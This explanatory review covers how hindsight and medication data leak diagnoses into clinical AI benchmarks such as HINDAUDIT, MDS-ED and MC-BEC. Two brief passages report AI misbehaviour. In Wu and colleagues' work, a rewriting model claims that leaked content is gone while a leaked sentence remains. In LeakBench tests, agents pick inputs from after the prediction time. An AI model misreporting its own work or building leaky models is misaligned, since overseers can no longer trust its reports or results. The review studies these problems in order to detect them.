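In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used an audit called HINDAUDIT to measure how much easier these texts make a diagnosis. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC, each in one of 50 common diagnosis groups. For 1,053 of the test patients, they gave four openly available language models four versions of each case and asked for the most likely group.

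| Version of the case | What it contains | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and the main reason for coming to hospital | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time text | The same, plus vital signs and other details from triage, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | A language model's summary of the story before hospital, based on the discharge record | 39.7% |
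| Discharge history | The discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% |

Random guessing would score about 2 per cent. The summaries raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points over the presentation-time text, and the discharge histories raised it by 19.8 points (the table's figures are rounded).

Zhu and colleagues copied the instructions of DiagGym, an earlier test environment built on MIMIC, including its check that the text does not directly name the diagnosis. The check rejected about a third of the summaries, yet 47 per cent of those that passed contained a word from the diagnosis. Deleting all such words from every version lowered accuracy on each by 3 to 5 points, but accuracy was still 14.8 points higher on the summaries than on the presentation-time text, about the same gap as before.

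Writing style explains little of the lead. When the same language model rewrote the presentation-time text as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the question had a larger effect, reducing one model's gain with the summaries from 14.9 to 10.0 points and with the discharge histories from 20.7 to 7.1.

Zhu and colleagues found these gaps while exploring the data, so they repeated the test on 1,091 patients whose cases no language model had yet diagnosed. They decided beforehand that the test would succeed only if both gaps were statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The summaries scored 11.1 points higher and the discharge histories 18.1 points higher. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but all the patients came from the same Boston hospital. None of the models was a leading commercial one, so the gap could be larger or smaller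 for the strongest current systems.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

Some of the extra information was probably available at the bedside. MIMIC has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the presentation-time text lacks the patient's own account of the illness beyond the main complaint. It also leaves out the home medication list, although staff ask for one on arrival. Hindsight could therefore have contributed at most 14 points in this comparison, and perhaps far fewer.

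Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented patient. The presentation-time text describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary adds two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain, which together point to bleeding in the gut. She might have mentioned both on arrival, or someone who knew the diagnosis might have picked them out of a long record. The ibuprofen also shows that a drug clue need not be treatment-related leakage, since she took it before she became ill, it may have caused the bleeding, and any doctor would want to know about it.

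The summaries helped most with diseases that doctors usually confirm with a scan or procedure. Accuracy rose by 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 34 for stroke caused by a blocked artery. It did not rise for headache or for nausea and vomiting, where the patient's complaint is practically the same as the diagnosis.

### Higher scores, but almost the same ranking

Zhu and colleagues ran six language models as agents that could order up to eight examinations and see the patient's real results before answering. The agents' mean accuracy was 30.7 per cent when they started from the presentation-time text, 37.9 per cent from the summary and 43.2 per cent from the discharge history. The gaps were smaller than for models that only read the text, presumably because the examinations supplied some of the same information.

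Only two of the six agents swapped ranks between the presentation-time text and the summary, and their scores on the summary were nearly equal. This suggests that the choice of text matters little when ranking models of clearly different ability. The six agents' scores were too widely spread to test well whether the same is true of a leaderboard whose top models are a point or two apart.

Benchmark makers have tended to worry about a different leak, through simulated test results. When an agent orders a test that the patient never had, another language model often invents the result, and that model has usually been given the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that giving these simulators the diagnosis raised diagnostic scores based on their laboratory results by at most 1.4 points. A possible exception was a group of 175 patients with conditions that blood and urine tests usually reveal.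 One agent scored 4 points higher on these patients when the simulator had the full record instead of only the patient's sex and complaint, but this analysis was exploratory and did not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the rest of the record.

### Drugs were not the main clue in common emergencies

To find out which words mattered, Zhu and colleagues used a much simpler classifier that weighs single words and pairs of words. It named the right group for 49.1 per cent of the summaries. They then deleted one class of words at a time and retrained it. Deleting the words for treatment, diagnosis, tests, the hospital stay or medical history changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. With all five classes deleted, accuracy was 49.9 per cent, 14 points higher than when the classifier used the main complaint alone.

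The most heavily weighted words were mostly symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for intestinal obstruction. This is good evidence that drugs don't explain most of the gap. Removing every treatment from these summaries would have done almost nothing to improve a benchmark built from them.

This result is limited, however. Zhu and colleagues deleted the treatment words from the summaries, which were supposed to describe the time before hospital and so probably mentioned few hospital treatments. They did not repeat the test on the discharge histories, where more treatments are likely to appear. They also ran it only on the classifier, which ignored any word found in fewer than three training texts and so could learn nothing from a drug that appeared in only two. A language model may have learned from its general training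 what that drug treats.

An average can also hide a serious leak in a small group of patients. Roughly,

change in accuracy = share of cases with a revealing drug × (accuracy with the drug − accuracy without it)

In an invented example, 3 per cent of emergency cases mention a drug that reveals the diagnosis, and the mention raises accuracy on those cases from 45 to 75 per cent. Deleting these mentions would lower overall accuracy by 0.9 points, which is within the change that Zhu and colleagues observed. If 30 per cent of cases mentioned such a drug, deleting the mentions would lower overall accuracy by 9 points.

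### Masking a word or deleting it

Many benchmark makers replace the diagnosis with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Zhu and colleagues found that this gave the classifier a new clue.

| Treatment of diagnosis words | Accuracy on summaries | Accuracy on discharge histories |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Replaced with a placeholder | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Deleted | 49.5% | 55.8% |

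A trained classifier predicted the diagnosis more easily when it was replaced with a placeholder than when it was deleted. This is probably because doctors name some diagnoses more often than others, and in different parts of the text, so the number and position of the placeholders depend on the disease. The choice between placeholders and deletion made little difference to the language models' results. For one model, the gap between summary and presentation-time text was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. Placeholders are therefore mainly a problem for researchers who use a trained classifier to check whether their masking worked.

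Replacing drug names with placeholders could cause the same problem. Six placeholders in a row would still show that a patient takes six drugs, which is a clue to the patient's age and illness. Deleting the names can also leave traces, such as a sentence that gives a dose but no drug.

One of Zhu and colleagues' planned tests was also misleading. It compared the average probability that two classifiers gave to the correct diagnosis, one using the summaries and the other using only the complaint. The averages were almost identical, at 0.192 and 0.190, so the test found no leak. But the summary classifier was right 49.1 per cent of the time and the complaint classifier only 35.7 per cent. The averages were close because the summary classifier gave lower probabilities to its answers.

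### Why rare diseases may be different

Some evidence points to treatment clues in tests of rare diseases. Jian Yang, Peilin Liu and colleagues examined such tests in *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (2026). (They are not the Yang and colleagues who studied clinical judgement as a shortcut.) According to Zhu and colleagues, the audit showed that language models infer diagnoses from "retrospective therapeutic cues" in clinical narratives, meaning treatments mentioned in texts written after the event. Zhu and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect. They also caution that their own results, from 50 common groups of diagnoses, may not hold for rare diseases.

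Some drugs are likely to reveal the diagnosis more clearly than others. Doctors give heparin for heart attacks, for clots in the leg or lung, and to prevent clots in patients who have none. Trofinetide, however, is approved only for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder of brain development. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) uses language models to study patients who take it. A model that reads "trofinetide" can infer the diagnosis without any other information about the patient. The drug's likelihood ratio for Rett syndrome should be far higher than metformin's for diabetes.

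A treatment clue also helps more in rare-disease tests because the question is harder. Zhu and colleagues' models chose from 50 groups, and the main complaint alone got them a quarter of the way. A rare-disease test may have thousands of possible answers, so a drug that narrows them to one can make a very hard case easy. Case reports often describe the treatment and how the patient responded, since that may be the reason for publishing them.

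However, most rare diseases have no drug approved specifically for them. Their patients take steroids, painkillers or anti-epileptic drugs that would fit hundreds of diagnoses. The leak is therefore likely to occur mainly in the minority of diseases that have a specific treatment, and its effect on a benchmark's score will depend on how many of those diseases the benchmark includes. A benchmark maker could check for this effect by reporting scores for those diseases separately.

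### Which filters cover drugs

Recent benchmarks differ in whether their filters cover drugs or only diagnosis names. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) turns records and case reports into simulated conversations with patients. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses case reports to build questions about 403 rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that works through rare-disease cases in stages. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) tests methods that rank possible diseases.

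| Source | What is removed or withheld | What happens to drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Results, diagnoses, treatments and events from the current visit | Current treatment removed, home medications kept |
| Chouayfati and colleagues | Cases whose history names the disease, and the conclusions of radiology reports | Current medications kept in the patient's record |
| Ning and colleagues | Title, abstract, conclusion, captions, and the diagnosis with its other names | No specific filter |
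| *RareLens* | Information from later stages of care | Treatment stored separately and withheld until after diagnosis |
| *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* | Everything except standard terms for the patient's signs and symptoms | All removed |

Ning and colleagues replace the diagnosis and its aliases with a placeholder, then reject any case in which the name still appears. But a report on Fabry disease could pass this filter and still mention agalsidase, an enzyme that doctors give only for that disease. For questions about which examination to do next, they also end the case text at a point in time, but they describe no such cutoff for questions about the diagnosis. Their automated audit for leftover answers might catch some drug clues, though they do not list drugs among the things it checks for.

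Chouayfati and colleagues write that excluding histories that name the disease and removing radiology conclusions makes their hospital narratives suitable for testing "without leakage". Zhu and colleagues' results make this claim hard to accept, because deleting diagnosis names did not narrow their gap. Keeping current medications is easier to defend, because patients can tell a doctor what they take.

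The strictest approach is to list what the input may contain and exclude everything else. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* allows only standardised terms for signs and symptoms, so no drug can appear. The paper also describes planting a disease name in the input to confirm that the checking program would find it. Even so, in 34.7 per cent of cases a symptom and the correct disease had a word in common. The drawback of this approach is that the model no longer has to read a doctor's account of a patient, which is a large part of what a language model would do in practice.

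The diagnosis can still leak after drugs are removed from the case text. Some diagnostic systems look up symptoms in a reference database built partly from published case reports. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) found that for 199 of 370 test patients, the database's entry for the correct disease cited the report on that same patient. A simple ranking method put the correct disease first for 31.7 per cent of these patients, compared with 15.2 per cent of the others. The first group may just have had easier cases. But when *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) kept the same patients and removed only the clues linked to their own reports, accuracy fell sharply.

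In a benchmark paper, "data leakage" may instead mean that models memorised published cases during training. *DiagnosisArena* (2025) checks for this in a section titled "Data leakage". A benchmark can pass that check and still contain a treatment that reveals the diagnosis.

### Rebuilding the history as it stood on arrival

Wu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to remove treatments while keeping the history readable. Their benchmark covers 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain in MIMIC. They had a language model rewrite each discharge history as a doctor could have written it when the patient arrived. They told the model to keep the symptoms, past illnesses and usual medications, and to remove everything that happened or was discovered after arrival.

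The model removed treatments from 7,393 histories and diagnoses from 4,754, so at least 2,639 histories contained a treatment that it removed but no diagnosis. A filter for diagnosis names would have left these histories unchanged. Not all of these treatments would have revealed the diagnosis, since many patients with chest pain get aspirin whatever the cause. Wu and colleagues do not report how much the removals lowered accuracy.

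They also found that the rewriting model could not reliably check its own rewrites. Its output sometimes stated that all the leaked content had been removed when a leaked sentence was still there word for word. They added a separate program that searches each history for results, diagnoses, treatments and events from the current visit, and sends the history back for rewriting up to twice if it finds any.

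Rewriting a case to remove a sentence about heparin does not undo the original writer's choice of what else to mention. One of Wu and colleagues' example patients had a clot in the lung. In his rewritten history, he had never had a clot before and had not recently travelled or been immobile. Doctors ask about these things when a clot is possible. His pain was worse on breathing, so the emergency doctor may well have asked about them on arrival. But the writer may also have included them because a scan had already found the clot.

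The alternative is to use text from before the diagnosis. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* used 75 published hospital cases and cut each one off before the expert began discussing possible diagnoses. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used hospital admission records. Both approaches exclude treatment that began after the cut-off. But an earlier doctor may already have started a drug for a suspected disease, and a readmitted patient may already be on treatment for a known one.

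*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) presents 188 real lung cases to models in three stages, each limited to what was available at that point. Cao and Chen report that leading models did well with the complete record but struggled when given the cases stage by stage. As with the earlier cut-offs in the Epic sepsis test, some of that difference may come from having less evidence rather than from leakage.

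Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded at presentation, or at least reporting a presentation-time score alongside the main score. To isolate the effect of drugs, researchers would also have to test language models on the same case with and without its treatments. HINDAUDIT made this comparison only with the word-weighing classifier.

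## What benchmark datasets leave out, and why

Treatments are easier to remove from hospital tables than from written cases, where someone has to find them sentence by sentence. Hospital databases record drugs in separate tables, which a benchmark can leave out. Several emergency care benchmarks do this, though their stated reasons differ, and the remaining data usually still contain traces of treatment.

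### MDS-ED and its reasons

*Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) describes MDS-ED, the emergency benchmark mentioned earlier because several of its targets are treatments. The benchmark draws on the MIMIC records of adults who had an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) within 90 minutes of arriving in the emergency department. Its inputs come from the same 90 minutes and consist of one ten-second ECG and 470 other values covering age, sex, race, height, weight, the triage nurse's urgency rating, vital signs and laboratory results.

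A model has to use these inputs to predict which of 1,428 diagnosis codes the patient will have at discharge and which of 15 kinds of deterioration will follow. The dataset has 129,057 samples from 71,098 patients. The best model reached an average AUROC of 0.826 for the diagnoses and 0.912 for deterioration.

Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues give two reasons for excluding patients' previous medications. Patients take them at irregular times and doses, and the drugs could bias the predictions because doctors give certain drugs at a particular severity or stage of a disease.

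Irregular times and doses complicate the use of records of drugs that nurses give in hospital. These irregularities matter much less for a home medication list, where a researcher can record each drug as present or absent and ignore the dose. MIMIC has such a list for emergency patients, and irregular times and doses alone would not justify leaving it out.

The worry about bias is better founded. As described earlier, a move from metformin to insulin can show how far a patient's diabetes has advanced. But MDS-ED has 1,428 diagnoses, and a drug that reveals one of them can be ordinary evidence for another. Insulin use reveals diabetes, but it is also the first thing a doctor would want to know about an unconscious patient whose blood sugar might be too low. The dataset's creators would have needed a separate list for each diagnosis to remove only the drugs that leak. Dropping all medications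 is far less work, but it also removes useful evidence.

Nobody knows how much excluding medications reduces leakage or accuracy. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues compared models with and without the ECG, and with and without markers for missing values, but they did not train one with medications added, so they did not measure either effect.

The main reason for leaving out medications also affects whether later versions of the benchmark should include them. If they are out because they are awkward to process, a version with cleaner data should put them back. If they are out because they leak the diagnosis, cleaner data would make the problem worse, since exact doses and dates would reveal even more about the stage of the disease. MDS-ED also omits the patient's main complaint, for a purely practical reason. Free text varies a lot, which would make it harder to test a model at other hospitals.

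### What the remaining inputs reveal

For every input, MDS-ED adds a flag that marks whether the value was recorded or filled in. If nobody measured a patient's lactate, the software inserts the median from the training patients and sets the flag. Together, the flags show which tests staff ran in the first 90 minutes. At most a quarter of the samples have a lactate result, and fewer than one in a hundred have a result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. When doctors order a test this selectively, the order is a clue to what they suspected. At Michigan, a lactate order was the most common first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

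When Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues removed the flags, the AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.815 for the diagnoses and from 0.912 to 0.899 for deterioration. These differences probably understate the value of knowing which tests staff ran, because the filled-in values also reveal this. If tens of thousands of patients have exactly the same lactate value, a flexible model can learn that this value means "not tested".

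Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, tried to prevent missing values from revealing information in a dementia risk score for UK Biobank participants. They replaced each missing value with one drawn at random from other participants, so that filled-in values looked like any others. An earlier dementia model scored 0.841 with this method, compared with 0.847 when its inputs showed which values were missing. Some of that small loss may be noise from the random values, but the gaps in the data clearly carried information. Dementia developed in 1.8 per cent of participants who had all of the score's final inputs and in 3.6 per cent of those missing three or four.

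Whether the pattern of tests counts as leakage in MDS-ED depends on what the model is for. A doctor who wants a second opinion at 90 minutes has already ordered the tests, so the model can use that information. A hospital that wants a warning before anyone suspects a problem would get little from a model that relies on which tests its doctors have ordered.

Measurements can also reveal which drugs a patient is taking. Warfarin, which prevents clots, raises the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. MDS-ED has nearly 45,000 INR results. A patient with an INR of 2.5 is quite likely to be taking warfarin, although liver disease can also raise the INR. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and digoxin, an old heart drug, changes the shape of the ECG.

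No exclusion list can remove the effects of treatment on the ECG, because they are part of the patient's physical state. They are also weaker evidence of a diagnosis than a drug's name. Still, the ECG alone gave a higher average AUROC for the diagnoses (0.768) than the 470 other inputs (0.747), though with a different kind of model. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues leave the question of which ECG patterns the model uses to later work. Until that is known, we can't tell how much of the model's success comes from disease and how much from the effects of treatment.

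The urgency rating also reflects clinical judgement. A triage nurse rates each patient from 1 to 5 after seeing them and hearing what is wrong, and may well have asked which drugs they take.

### Treatments and old diagnoses among the targets

MDS-ED keeps drugs out of the inputs but uses them to define some of the labels. A patient counts as positive for vasopressors or inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat) if the emergency department's drug cabinet recorded one of a short list of drugs within 24 hours. All three drugs on the inotrope list are also on the vasopressor list, so the two targets overlap heavily. Mechanical ventilation and ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs and sometimes the heart, are also targets. Two more targets are admissions to intensive care, so six of the 15 targets depend directly on what staff decided to do.

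The benchmark masks a target if the event happened before the 90-minute mark, so a model gets no credit for predicting a treatment that had already begun. This works for drugs from the cabinet, which records exact times. For ventilation, ECMO and cardiac arrest, the benchmark had only dates, and it counted events on the same day or the next. A patient put on a ventilator 20 minutes after arrival can therefore still count as a future case, even though her blood gas results and vital signs may already reflect the ventilator by minute 90.

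The AUROC was 0.959 for ventilation and 0.986 for cardiac arrest, but both scores may come partly from events that were already over. For example, the codes for cardiac arrest include V12.53, the American code for a personal history of cardiac arrest.

Six of the targets describe acute deterioration within about a day. Severe hypoxemia, an oxygen saturation of 85 per cent or less, is the only one that depends on a measurement instead of a treatment or a code. It is also the worst predicted, with an AUROC of 0.698, while the other five range from 0.924 to 0.986. This gap is weak evidence that models predict doctors' decisions better than patients' conditions, because there were only 555 cases of hypoxemia and a single low reading can come from a sensor slipping off a finger. The model also predicted deaths well, and deaths are not treatments.

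A different problem with the diagnoses is that patients already knew about many of them. Among the best-predicted codes are severe chronic kidney disease with high blood pressure (0.976), type 1 diabetes with kidney disease (0.966) and unspecified dementia (0.857). A patient on dialysis, for example, already knows that her kidneys have failed. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues write that predicting chronic conditions like these supports ongoing monitoring and management, but doctors do not need a prediction to monitor a disease already recorded in the patient's notes.

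Leaving out the medications hides from the model something the doctor can read, but it doesn't turn these old cases into new ones. Omitting them makes sense if the aim is to learn how much disease an ECG and a few blood tests can reveal, a question the same group had studied before. To show that such a model could find undiagnosed disease, they would have to score it on patients with no record of the disease, for the same reasons as in the Maine study. The task is also an odd simulation of decisions in an emergency department, because the doctor there would have the drug list.

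### How other benchmarks decide

Benchmarks differ on whether they include medications. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues compare MDS-ED with five earlier projects, of which three include medications and two do not. The table covers some of these projects and several others.

| Benchmark | Medications as inputs | Time limit | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-ED | Out | First 90 minutes | Irregular times and doses; possible bias |
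| MC-BEC | In, both home drugs and drugs given during the visit | First 15 minutes in a room for deterioration; later for other tasks | Covers as many kinds of data as possible; removes only what reveals the decision to admit |
| EHRSHOT | In | Long-term record, not a single visit | Tests models of coded patient histories |
| MIMIC-ED-Assist | Out | Triage, followed by emergency laboratory tests | Inputs chosen with emergency clinicians |
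| MedJev, triage tasks | Out, including the home list | Triage | Only information available at that moment |
| MedJev, hospital tasks | In | 24 hours after admission, or discharge | Only information available at that moment |
| *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* | Out | First hour | No later decisions or interventions |
| *Representation Before Training*, intensive care tasks | In | First 24 hours after admission | Removes patients already on a ventilator from the ventilation task |

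The EHRSHOT entry follows the comparison by Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues. EHRSHOT's tasks include predicting future diagnoses, so they require the same care with patients already on treatment as the Maine model did.

In *Multimodal Clinical Benchmark for Emergency Care (MC-BEC)*, Chen, Kansal and colleagues (2023) tested what medication data adds to prediction, using 102,731 emergency visits at Stanford. Their models predict whether a patient with normal vital signs will deteriorate within two hours, whether a patient will be admitted or sent home, and whether a patient will return within two weeks. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a model with no predictive ability scores the share of positive cases.

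Adding medications to the diagnoses and basic data changed the score by no more than 0.01 on any task. In a second test, Chen and colleagues trained a model on all the data and then withheld the medications when they tested it. The scores for deterioration and admission stayed the same to two decimal places. The scores for return visits fell by 0.02 or 0.03, such as from 0.16 to 0.13 for a return within a week. They call these drops notable, but withholding any other kind of data except diagnoses lowered the scores at least as much.

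Chen and colleagues' results are decent evidence that medications do little harm, or good, in short-term forecasts of vital signs. They have no bearing on whether metformin reveals diabetes, because MC-BEC has no diagnosis task, so they don't show that MDS-ED's makers worried needlessly. MC-BEC's deterioration label depends on heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and no drug on a home list reveals whether a patient's blood pressure will drop in the next hour. The models also read drug names through a general medical language model, which may have obscured differences between drugs.

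Orders mattered much more than drugs. Adding them raised the score for predicting admission from 0.71 to 0.79, and withholding them from the full model lowered it from 0.82 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues had already removed orders that could reveal the decision, such as a request for a consultation with an admitting team. Some of the remaining effect must be legitimate, since sicker patients need more tests. But the filter may have missed a few revealing orders, such as the COVID-19 tests that many hospitals ran before moving patients to a ward in 2020 to 2022.

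For the deterioration task, Chen and colleagues excluded patients rather than inputs. They left out anyone whose vital signs were abnormal at triage or in the first 15 minutes, because predicting low blood pressure in someone who already has it would be trivial. *Representation Before Training* also excludes patients who are already on a ventilator.

*ED-Copilot* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIC-ED-Assist, a dataset for testing whether a model can choose laboratory tests that quickly identify high-risk patients. The dataset contains nine pieces of triage information and 68 tests in 12 groups, but no medications. Patients had an average of 4.7 groups of tests, and their other results are blank because nobody ordered those tests.

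The model can only choose from tests the patient actually had, so a doctor has already narrowed the options. If a patient has a result for troponin, a test for heart damage, a doctor thought her heart might be the problem. The same paper also reports that, in a simulation where the model could order any test, it still performed competitively when it had more time.

In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) apply one rule to six tasks based on patient records: the model may use only what was available at the index time. Under this rule, some tasks include medications and others don't. For predictions at triage, they remove the home medication list and all later medications. For predictions 24 hours after admission, they keep drugs from the previous year up to that hour. For predictions of admission two hours after arrival, they keep older records and new laboratory results but drop everything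 else that staff recorded after the patient arrived.

This rule is easy to check, and it establishes whether a model would have the information. However, it does not exclude drugs that make a prediction pointless. One of the 24-hour tasks is to predict death in hospital, but by 24 hours the record may show vasopressors or the morphine that doctors give to dying patients, and the rule allows both. At triage the rule can be too strict, because a patient can tell the nurse about his insulin before anyone has added it to the medication list.

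*Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* uses only data from the first hour and excludes later interventions. Its reduced version simulates a mass-casualty incident by including little beyond vital signs. But it still contains treatment information, in the form of flags for oxygen support and breathing devices, which can include ventilators.

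As described earlier, models restricted to vital signs lost less accuracy for transfers to intensive care than for deaths, which suggested that transfers closely follow the patient's condition. The flags are another possible explanation, because a patient on a ventilator needs an intensive care bed regardless of pulse. The device and consciousness data also come from a MIMIC table of intensive care charts, and patients with no entry get the value "unknown". Any other value in the first hour may therefore mean that the patient was already in intensive care.

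### Two published exclusion lists

Removing inputs disease by disease is possible when there are only a few diseases. In *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021; not the group that made MIMIC-ED-Assist) did this for models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at four German hospitals. They published the "disease specific leaking features" they removed from each model.

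| Disease | Terms removed from clinical notes | Laboratory results removed |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium | Anything containing "delir" | None |
| Sepsis | Sepsis, septic, SIRS (an older set of warning signs) | Interleukin-6, procalcitonin |
| Acute kidney injury | Kidney, urine output, nephritis, blood filtration, creatinine, urea, furosemide and others | Creatinine, urea, uric acid, urine protein and others |

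Furosemide, which clears excess fluid, is the only medicine on the list. The software deleted the word "furosemide" from doctors' notes but left furosemide prescriptions in the drug table. Antibiotics are missing from the sepsis list, and haloperidol, which doctors often give to agitated patients with delirium, is also missing.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that medications may still leak the diagnosis. They explain that they postponed filtering by drug class because only two of the four hospitals supplied drug records, and neither used ATC, the international coding system for drugs. Practical difficulties were a reason to keep medications in their data but to exclude them from MDS-ED.

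The labels in this study are discharge codes with no time of onset, so Sun and colleagues could not cut each record off just before the patient became delirious. They tested the models with data from the day of admission and again with data from the whole stay, and the average AUROC for delirium rose from 0.82 to 0.95. They attributed the increase to having more data. But the data from the whole stay also include whatever staff did after they noticed the delirium, and the list of names is the only safeguard against the model using those records.

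Masking the medications lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0013. This is only limited evidence against leakage, because few training records contained any medication (13 to 18 per cent at one hospital and 5 to 7 per cent at the other). The notes may also have mentioned the same drugs, in which case masking the drug table would not have hidden the treatment. For delirium, terms from the notes were the most important inputs, and masking them lowered the AUROC by about 0.08.

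The kidney list has the opposite fault. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, so results from after the onset would reveal the diagnosis. But the list also removes first-day creatinine results, and a slightly raised result that early is one of the best warnings of the injury. A time limit could have kept the early result and dropped the later ones.

Kavaklı and Tek removed inputs by category when building their dementia score. They started with about 500,000 people in UK Biobank, excluded those who already had dementia, and reviewed the available data field by field before training any model. They decided which fields to drop without considering how well each one predicted dementia, and they published all 3,452 excluded entries. Of these, 2,692 could leak the outcome or came from after the start of the study, such as hospital diagnoses and the dates on which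 diseases first appeared. Another 243 concerned the running of the study, such as timestamps, and 201 concerned COVID-19. Smaller groups covered topics such as job history, air pollution and the quality of laboratory tests.

Drugs have no separate group. Kavaklı and Tek removed the codes for individual medications at an earlier step, along with self-reported illnesses and operations. The final score still includes the number of medications a person takes and whether they take other prescription drugs. People who later developed dementia took a median of four medications at the start, while everyone else took a median of two.

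Keeping the number of medications but removing their names is a reasonable compromise. The name donepezil would indicate dementia, but a count of four could come from drugs for high blood pressure, arthritis and stomach problems. The count still reflects contact with doctors as well as ill health, and people who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed.

Other choices are harder to understand. Kavaklı and Tek excluded self-rated health because it might reflect undiagnosed illness, yet the score uses a question about long-standing illness or disability. Undiagnosed illness is arguably what a risk score should detect. Their list is public, so readers can at least criticize such choices.

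### Discharge codes that researchers use anyway

Diagnosis codes from the same admission are easier to rule out as inputs than medications, which can be available at the time of prediction and still make it pointless. Coders finalise the codes after the patient has left, so a model used on the ward could not have them, and MIMIC's documentation includes a warning against using them for predictions within that admission. Ramadan and colleagues nevertheless found them among the inputs of 37 of the 92 studies they checked, or 40 per cent. They had selected prediction studies by citations per year, 50 for each of the two latest versions of MIMIC, so these were papers that other researchers read and build on.

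Ramadan and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the discharge codes to predict death. All three had an AUROC of at least 0.971, and one reached 0.976. But they did not train a matching model on clean inputs, such as codes from earlier admissions, so they could not measure how much the discharge codes added.

In one of the models, the most important code was a "do not resuscitate" order, which records a decision by the patient or family and the doctors. Another of the 20 most important codes was a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that coders and doctors document a scratched eye mainly when nothing worse is wrong, which would make the code a sign that the patient will live. Someone checking the inputs for leakage would think this code harmless.

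American hospitals mark whether each condition was present on admission, but keeping only the codes marked as present does not prevent leakage either. Coders add the mark after they assign the code, so neither was available on the first day. Codes for chronic diseases carried over from earlier visits are safer, provided that they really come from those visits.

Ramadan and colleagues propose that every paper include a short statement on the availability of its inputs. For each type of data, the statement would give the source, the authors' assumptions about timing and how these fit the intended use. Such a statement would have immediately exposed the leakage in studies that used discharge codes. It would expose the leakage from metformin on a home medication list only if the authors also stated what the doctor using the model already knows.

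## How to decide whether a medication input should be excluded

Whether to exclude a drug from a model's inputs depends as much on the prediction as on the drug. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues propose considering a prediction's cadence, perspective and applicability, all of which can be applied to a medication list. They count some label leakage as appropriate.

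Cadence is when and how often the model makes predictions. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for the schedule on which new data reach a model, such as every hour. A model that scores a patient only on arrival receives just the drugs she takes at home, while one that scores her every hour also receives the antibiotics a doctor orders at 11 a.m. In a sepsis model, antibiotics could therefore be harmless as an input on arrival but leak the diagnosis later that morning.

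Perspective can mean the position of the person who receives the prediction, including what that person already knows. An emergency doctor who can see the medication list learns nothing from a model that infers diabetes from metformin. The same inference saves work for a clerk who checks thousands of finished records for missing diagnosis codes and cannot read every list.

Applicability depends on which patients and which decision the prediction is for. The Maine hypertension model was meant for people without hypertension, so the study should have excluded patients taking amlodipine for high blood pressure.

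Yang and colleagues ask developers for similar details: the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates.

### Four questions, in order

With these details settled, a researcher can take one drug and one target at a time and ask:

1. Who will use the prediction, and when? The answer fixes the index time and what the user already knows.
2. Will the record exist at that moment? If not, exclude it, however well it predicts.
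3. Did a clinician give the drug because the patient had the target condition, or because someone suspected it? Drugs given in preparation for the outcome count too, such as a sedative before ventilation. If the answer is no, keep the drug.
4. Would a prediction that rests on the drug tell the user anything new? If so, keep it. If not, exclude either the drug or the patients who take it.

Software can do most of the work of checking whether a record existed at the index time. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, a set of automated checks for prediction models built by AI agents, give each input an availability of 1 if its time is no later than the prediction time, and 0 otherwise. An input calculated from several others gets the lowest value among them:

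availability of a calculated input = min(availability of its sources)

A count of a patient's drugs would therefore fail the check if it included one prescribed after the index time. A calculated input with no documented source also fails, because an unexplained "risk score" could contain a late record. The check traces an input's sources instead of relying on its name, so renaming a column does not change the result. A filter based on names failed in the same tests.

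Stating the index time matters even more when software chooses the inputs. Bao and colleagues had AI agents build models to predict death in hospital. Agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose an input from after the index time in all ten runs without an instruction to predict at admission, and in none of the ten runs with one. But stating the index time would not exclude a home medication list, which exists at admission, so someone still has to check what the drugs are for.

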